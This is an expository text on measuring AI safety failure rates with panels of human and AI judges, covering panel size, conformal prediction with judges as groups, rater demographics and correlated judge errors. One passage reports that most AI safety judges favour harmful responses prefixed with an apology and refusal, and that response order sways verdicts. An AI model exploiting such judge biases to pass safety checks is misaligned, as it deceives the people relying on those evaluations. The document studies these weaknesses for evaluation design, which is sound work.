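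Pairwise verdicts also depend on which answer comes first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second, and for one system the gap was 25 points. The median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of this kind was smaller, at 7.0 points. Showing every pair in both orders balances out the bias but doubles the number of verdicts.

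A safety team can use pairwise judging to check whether a new version is worse than the old one. It cannot get a failure rate that way, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous. Someone has to decide what counts as a failure, so the rate again depends on how strict that person is.

#### Human panels

Human judges can need just as large a panel. In *Validity, reliability and feasibility of a new observation rating tool* (Haring, Klaarwater and colleagues, 2020), six clinical lecturers rated the same 15 recordings of medical students interviewing patients. A generalizability coefficient of 0.7 required six raters with one rating form and seven with another. The interaction between student and rater accounted for about a quarter of the variance, more than differences between students did.

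Those figures leave out severity because Haring and colleagues wanted to rank the students. If severity is counted as error, the published variance components imply that the first form needs about eight raters and the second about ten.

### More verdicts per item or more items

Several studies of human labels seem to contradict the advice to spread verdicts over many items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated verdicts that resembled those in real datasets, including ratings of toxic comments, to find how many verdicts it takes to tell a nearly perfect model from a slightly worse one. When they used a common measure, the average distance between a model's ratings and the mean human rating, they needed at least 25 verdicts per item even with 1,000 items. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 verdicts per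 item could be the best choice.

A follow-up, *Forest vs Tree*, extended the work to categorical labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: collecting more verdicts per item again helped more than adding items, and a total of 1,000 verdicts or fewer could be enough if each item received more than ten.

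These studies measure how far a model is from human opinion on each item, and it takes many verdicts to know that opinion. A failure rate, by contrast, is a single average, in which errors on individual items largely cancel. Homan and colleagues similarly found that more items and fewer verdicts per item worked better for a simpler measure, which counts only how often one model is closer to human opinion than the other. Li and colleagues also cite Dorner and Hardt, who found that a large budget can be better spent on new items than on repeated labels for certain yes-or-no comparisons.

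The early studies also treat every verdict as independent, but real judges label many items and bring the same habits to each. Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of this assumption using DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations in which all 123 raters judged the safety of every conversation. They created thousands of artificial datasets from it by resampling (*bootstrapping*) in two ways. One method drew a new set of raters for each conversation. The other drew one set of raters and used their verdicts on all the conversations.

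In each dataset they compared a good model with one that had 20% or 30% of its responses scrambled. The table gives the smallest number of verdicts that produced a statistically significant difference when 20% of the responses were scrambled.

| Measure | New raters for each conversation | Same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of items on which a model is closer | 2,500 | 5,000 |
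| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Accuracy against the most common label | 25,000 | Not reached with 50,000 |

The tests covered only a handful of budgets, such as 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000, so the exact ratios mean little. With 30% scrambled, the necessary budget was mostly the same under both methods, although the evidence was weaker when the raters stayed the same. The variance formula predicts the direction of the difference, because a rater's severity doesn't average out over conversations labelled by the same rater.

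The pattern also appeared in a set of toxic comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. Keeping each batch with its raters raised the budget for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 verdicts, with 30% scrambled.

Small panels are sometimes enough. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. Its results on six datasets with low agreement hardly changed between 3 and 10 human verdicts per item, and the paper recommends three verdicts on at least 100 items. However, comparing an AI judge with people on the same items is less demanding than bounding a failure rate.

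### The strictest of nine judges

A precise average across judges is of little use to a hospital whose own reviewer is unusually strict. To extend the guarantee to that reviewer, we can apply the rank argument behind conformal prediction to judges instead of items.

A judge's personal threshold for the claim filter is the lowest setting at which that judge would accept 90% of outputs. We assume for now that each judge has labelled enough outputs for us to know this threshold exactly. The system uses the strictest (highest) threshold from a panel of m judges. A new judge will be dissatisfied only if their threshold is higher than every threshold on the panel.

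If the m + 1 judges are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the strictest. The new judge is therefore the strictest with probability 1/(m + 1), or less if there are ties, and the filter satisfies the new judge with probability at least

m/(m + 1).

One judge gives 50%, three give 75%, nine give 90% and nineteen give 95%. The calculation doesn't depend on how severity is distributed. The same reasoning applies to a certificate that reports the highest failure rate any judge on the panel found. With nine judges, the chance that a tenth would report a higher rate is at most 10%.

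With nine judges, there is at least a 90% chance that the new judge would accept at least 90% of outputs. The chance that this judge accepts any one output could therefore be as low as 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. It will usually be higher, because even a judge who accepts fewer than 90% of outputs still accepts many of them.

A panel of nine also has the drawback that its strictest judge sets the threshold for everyone, however unusual that judge's standards are. With nineteen judges, the analyst can ignore the strictest and use the second-strictest judge's threshold, which still satisfies a new judge with probability 18/20, or 90%.

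The 90% is an average over panels, like coverage with a small calibration set. A panel of nine may contain only lenient people, and about 13% of nine-judge panels would produce a filter that satisfies fewer than 80% of all judges (0.8⁹ = 0.134). To be 95% confident that the filter satisfies at least 90% of all judges, the analyst needs a panel of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05.

### Conformal prediction with judges as groups

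Real judges label a limited number of outputs, so their personal thresholds are uncertain too. Statisticians have studied this problem as prediction for *hierarchical data*, which are data that come in groups, such as pupils grouped by school. Here each judge is a group, and its members are the scores of the answers that judge labelled.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish between predicting for a new group and predicting for one already in the data. Here each judge is a group. Scores from the same judge resemble one another, so a new judge's score is not exchangeable with the whole pool. Their simplest solution is to pick one score at random from each judge. These scores are exchangeable with the new one, so ordinary conformal prediction works. But 50 judges with 100 labels each then count as only 50 observations,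 and another random pick could give quite a different threshold.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use all the scores:

1. Give each of the m judges a total weight of 1/(m + 1), divided equally among that judge's scores.
2. Put the remaining weight of 1/(m + 1) on an infinitely high score, which stands for the judge nobody has seen.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest value that has at least 1 − α of the weight at or below it.

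The result is a full 1 − α guarantee that a new judge would accept a new output, averaged over judges and outputs. It requires *hierarchical exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the judges, or the items within any one judge's batch, would not change the joint distribution.

The minimum of nine judges reappears. With eight, the infinite score has a weight of 1/9, or 11%, so no finite threshold reaches 90%, however many outputs each judge has labelled. With nine, the threshold is the highest score that any judge gave to any answer, which would usually delete nearly everything. With nineteen, it falls to about the 95th percentile of the observed scores, and with 99 to about the 91st. Nine is therefore the smallest panel for which the method can work at all, and a useful filter takes considerably more. (Dunn and colleagues count borderline cases differently and would require ten.)

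Leaving out the infinite score breaks the guarantee for small panels. In a simulation with a target of 80% and ten calibration groups of two observations each, Lee and colleagues found coverage of 77% without the infinite score and 86% with it.

Their theorem also applies to Monte Carlo conformal prediction, for which Stutz and colleagues could prove only a level of 1 − 2α. If we treat each item as a group and the labels drawn for it as the group's members, the threshold rule is the same as the one above. Lee and colleagues cover this case under the name "repeated measurements", so the method has the full 1 − α guarantee without halving α.

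The theorem doesn't directly apply when all the judges label the same items, because a difficult answer then gets a high score from everyone and we can't shuffle each judge's items separately. We can still shuffle whole rows and columns of the table of scores. By the same symmetry, each of the m × n observed scores gets a weight of 1/((m + 1)(n + 1)), and the infinite score gets the rest. A 90% guarantee then needs at least ten judges with 99 shared items, or nineteen judges with 18. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026) develops methods for tables of this kind, and often obtains smaller prediction sets by using the similarities within rows and columns.

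Before switching the system on, a hospital might also ask its reviewer to label a few outputs. The basic hierarchical method has to discard those verdicts because the new judge's short batch is not comparable with the panel's longer ones. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, use them while keeping the 1 − α guarantee. They choose a panel member at random and pretend that the new judge's batch will eventually be as long as that member's. They then drop that member from the calibration data, use half of the new judge's verdicts to adjust the scores to this judge, and add the other half to the calibration set.

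### An average or an unusual judge

In the hypothetical example, ten judges were enough to bound the average failure rate at about 6.5%. Hiring more judges would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it would not reduce the variation between judges. Even if we knew that the average was exactly 5%, individual judges' failure rates would still have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If those rates are normally distributed, one judge in ten would report a failure rate above 7.6%, and one in twenty would report a rate above 8.3%.

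When judges are well trained, one may be enough. If the standard deviation between judges were half a point instead of two, a single judge with 1,000 outputs would estimate the average with a standard error of 0.85 points, which many users would accept. The m/(m + 1) argument would still require nine judges for 90%, because it doesn't depend on how much judges differ. Using all nine would make the result only slightly more conservative, since the strictest would hardly be stricter than the rest.

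A regulator who oversees hundreds of hospitals may reasonably care about the average across reviewers, because strict and lenient ones balance out. A hospital with one reviewer is subject to that person's standard. If it already knows who the reviewer will be, it doesn't need a panel to account for differences between reviewers. It can have that person label a calibration set of 50 outputs and run ordinary split conformal prediction on those verdicts alone.

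## Which judges belong on the panel

The nine judges behind a certificate could be nine toxicologists, nine patients or nine AI models. Under the m/(m + 1) rule, a panel of nine has a 90% chance of including a judge at least as strict as the next one, but only if the next one is the same kind of judge. The 90% figure therefore means little until the certificate's author specifies the universe of judges. Anand's estimate of the panel needed for one benchmark fell from 25 judges to five when the universe changed, and Anand calls a reliability figure without a stated universe "undetermined".

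### Four universes and the claims they support

| Universe of judges | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as licensed pharmacists | A qualified person would find no dangerous error | Whether users understand the output or find it hurtful |
| Affected users, such as patients | The people who rely on the output would accept it | Errors that take training to notice |
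| The general public | A randomly chosen adult would not object | Technical errors, and harms that mostly affect a small group |
| Current AI models | Another AI judge of the same generation would pass it | Whether any person would |

A hospital that certifies dosage advice needs experts on the panel. A company whose chatbot serves the general public may need both experts and users, and could report a separate failure rate for each group. A panel of AI models can help check whether a result depends on one model, but it supports a claim about people only after its verdicts have been compared with human ones.

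The choice of judges can matter far more than sampling error. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The 123 raters all lived in the United States, and the researchers excluded 19 of them for careless work. A safety specialist at the company also labelled each conversation, and five other specialists checked the label.

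The specialists' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the specialists chose "unsafe", and in 4% only the majority did. The failure rate based on the specialists' labels was therefore 26 percentage points higher, while the usual margin of error with 350 items is about five points. The specialists also define the company's rating guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect their knowledge of company policy rather than greater skill at recognizing harm.

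### Who sees a harm

In one of these conversations, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters chose "unsafe". These groups are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 20–55% and 49–84%). The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

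One study fitted Bayesian multilevel models to safety ratings that 252 people in the United States and India gave to 1,340 conversations. These models estimate a separate offset for each rater and each conversation. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women's odds of choosing "unsafe" were about half those of White men.

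Age had a clear effect too, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The text reports fewer "safe" ratings from older people, while a figure caption reports fewer "unsafe" ones. The largest differences were between phases of data collection, which used different raters and partly different conversations. Some groups were also very small, and only ten raters were Indigenous.

A panel can therefore have the right number of women and the right number of South Asian people and still miss the views of South Asian women. One representative per group isn't enough either, because people within a group disagree. In the lynching example, nine White raters objected and seven Black raters did not.

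How much the mix of judges matters also depends on the type of harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels for judging AI-generated images and found 17 cases of bias that White raters would probably miss and other raters would flag. Age groups differed little on explicit or violent images. For a panel that checks drug doses, I expect differences in training to matter more than differences in age or race, though neither study tested this.

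### Error, unclear instructions and differing values

Judges may disagree because someone made a mistake, the instructions are unclear, or the judges have different values. Averaging is a good remedy only for mistakes.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* examines the rules that annotators appear to follow when they label safety.

In that 2026 paper, some annotators misunderstood what they were supposed to label. Others marked a response as unsafe because the chatbot deflected a harmful request without clearly refusing it. The official label was "safe", but the policy did not specify whether deflecting was enough. The AI judges in Messing's safety study disagreed about much the same question.

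Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are deflections, and half the judges fail all of them and the other half pass them all. Averaging the judges' labels adds five percentage points to the failure rate, but the people who wrote the policy presumably want deflections to add either ten or none. They need to decide which, rewrite the guide and have the judges label those outputs again.

If judges still disagree after reading a clear guide and taking a second look, the disagreement probably reflects their values. Averaging their judgments would then hide a real difference between people. The certificate's author should report how many judges objected, who they were and why they objected.

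Small panels make these causes hard to tell apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that when three annotators split two to one, the dissenter may just have misread the post. But if 23 people each had a 5% chance of misreading the conversation, it would be practically impossible for 16 of them to object by accident.

Filtering raters carelessly can also remove people for holding a minority view. Homan and colleagues used frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign of poor work, but inspected each suspect's ratings by hand before excluding anyone.

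### Four ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose a panel of 100 people judges the lynching conversation. If 80 of them have the White raters' 36% objection rate and the other 20 have the Black raters' 70% rate, about 29 + 14 = 43 people will object.

| Rule | Result for this conversation |
|---|---|
| Mean | Counts as 0.43 of a failure |
| Majority | Passes |
| Worst group | Fails, because 70% of one group objects |
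| Any single objection | Fails |

The real raters reached the opposite majority verdict, 61 to 43 if "unsure" counts as no objection. Aroyo and colleagues aimed to recruit equal numbers of raters from each of 12 combinations of age and race, so their panel did not mirror the population. A majority verdict can therefore depend as much on who is recruited as on the output being judged.

The mean counts the 43 objections in the failure rate but hides that they come disproportionately from one group. The worst-group rule reveals this but is noisier. If five groups of 21 people all had a true objection rate of 40%, the highest of the five observed rates would average about 52%. The rule also protects only the groups on the analyst's list.

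Under the single-objection rule, three people drawn at random from this panel would fail the conversation about 81% of the time, and ten would almost always fail it. A larger panel also fails more harmless outputs by mistake. If each of 100 judges independently objects to 2% of harmless outputs, the rule fails 87% of those outputs. The rule works better with a small panel whose members must give a reason someone else can check.

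*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such rules express different moral priorities, and that high-stakes choices between them may need public participation or institutional backing. At a minimum, the analyst should choose the rule before seeing the verdicts. Reporting both the mean and the worst group's rate would show users how the choice affects the result.

### What shared errors do to a panel

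More judges help less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n judges has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then dividing by n², gives the variance of the average error:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average error of n judges has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With independent judges the variance would be σ²/n, so the panel is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges, nine are equivalent to 1.8, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two.

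The same algebra applies to severity. In the earlier hypothetical example, ten judges who labelled the same 1,000 outputs estimated the failure rate with a standard error of 0.79 points. If their severities had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one company had trained them all, the standard error would rise to 1.56 points.

Recent studies have measured how often AI judges share errors, where an error is a verdict that differs from a trusted label. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better or safer of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers labels for online shopping.

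| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok, general quality | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok, safety | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

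Agreement among all the judges on a panel is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the human majority answer may not always be correct, but the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a test with fixed answers.

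Human annotators also share errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it does not account for habits that one person brings to every item.

#### Whether mixing developers helps

The evidence on whether mixing model families helps is inconsistent. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models. Anand's five open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, yet mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed.

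Kohli found that the correlation between judges was only slightly higher within model families (0.44) than across them (0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different families. Among the most capable models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 within one developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Knowing who developed each judge is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the correlation. In Kohli's data, a stable estimate took about 200 trusted items.

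Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation between their errors much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's equivalent size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general comparisons, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Independence alone doesn't justify adding an inaccurate judge, since a judge that chose at random would also make independent errors.

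A single good judge can beat a panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no AI jury that clearly beat its most accurate member on any of seven sets of ratings. However, the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every member. Finding the best judge also requires trusted labels.

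### A panel can be reliable and wrong

Adding judges doesn't reduce some shared errors at all. If every judge misses a random 20% of unsafe outputs, the failure rate averaged across the panel will be a fifth too low however many judges there are, even if each judge misses different outputs.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 AI judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. The judges had to pick the safer response or declare a tie. They agreed with trained human annotators on 62–71% of pairs overall, but on fewer than 60% of the pairs about self-harm.

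The researchers then had the judges compare responses with altered copies. One alteration added an apology and a refusal to the start but left the rest, including any harmful content, unchanged, so the right answer was a tie. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. In comparisons between different models, adding the apology to one model's responses shifted its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the responses shifted it by up to 29.

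Some judges that were consistent or agreed closely with people still favoured the apology. Mixtral 8x7B gave identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, but favoured the apology by 40 points. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement with people and favoured it by 66 points, while Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement, was almost unaffected. In a G study, a preference that all the judges share would look like a real difference between outputs and would raise the reliability coefficient.

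Combining three judges with opposing biases reduced the problem but did not remove it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The human annotators had a detailed guide that the AI judges did not, so unclear instructions may explain some of the disagreement.

#### Evidence from outside the panel

Checking whether a panel is right requires evidence other than its own verdicts. One option is to plant known errors, such as advice with a tenfold overdose, among ordinary outputs. If the panel catches all of 60 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The planted errors need to resemble real ones. The test should also include harmless outputs that look suspicious, because a panel that rejects everything would catch all 60 errors too.

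Later outcomes, such as injuries, complaints or corrected prescriptions, are closer to what users care about. Hardy and Kim measured one such outcome, what pupils had learned. But these outcomes arrive slowly, and many harms go unreported or have other causes.

Outside experts can also review a sample of outputs without seeing the panel's verdicts. Errors that the whole panel shares are in the unanimous verdicts, so an expert who sees only the disputed cases, which teams naturally send, will miss them. If 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's test, a random sample of 50 of them has a 99% chance of containing at least one error.

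### The case for one expert

A varied panel can be worse than one person who knows the subject. Suppose a pharmacist catches 90% of subtle dosage errors and a layperson catches 30%. A majority vote of nine laypeople would catch only about 10%, because at least five of them would have to notice the same error. The single-objection rule, which rejects an output if anyone objects, would catch 96%. But if each person also wrongly objects to 10% of safe outputs, the rule would reject 61% of safe outputs.

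A clear rubric can make experts nearly interchangeable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a detailed rubric to rate chatbot conversations had a reliability of about 0.77, and adding GPT-4o as another rater lowered it by only 0.01. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, two specialists in child sexual abuse material agreed on 97% of the relevant pairs.

The rubric may matter more than the judges' credentials. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria for chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians helped write the criteria, and human raters who were not all domain experts reached substantial agreement when using them. A single AI judge matched the human consensus slightly better than an AI jury did.

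Some questions also have answers that anyone competent can look up. If a formulary gives the maximum dose of a drug, one careful person who checks it is better than a panel vote.

But training and a rubric don't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses about mental health. Their inter-rater reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The paper attributes this to different clinical philosophies rather than carelessness. A certificate based on one psychiatrist's ratings would have depended heavily on which psychiatrist the developer hired.

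A developer who wants to rely on one expert can find out which situation applies by asking a second expert to label some of the same outputs independently. If they disagree because the rubric is vague, the developer can clarify it. If each expert has a defensible clinical reason for their labels, a more detailed rubric can produce agreement only by adopting one philosophy, and the certificate should then state which one.
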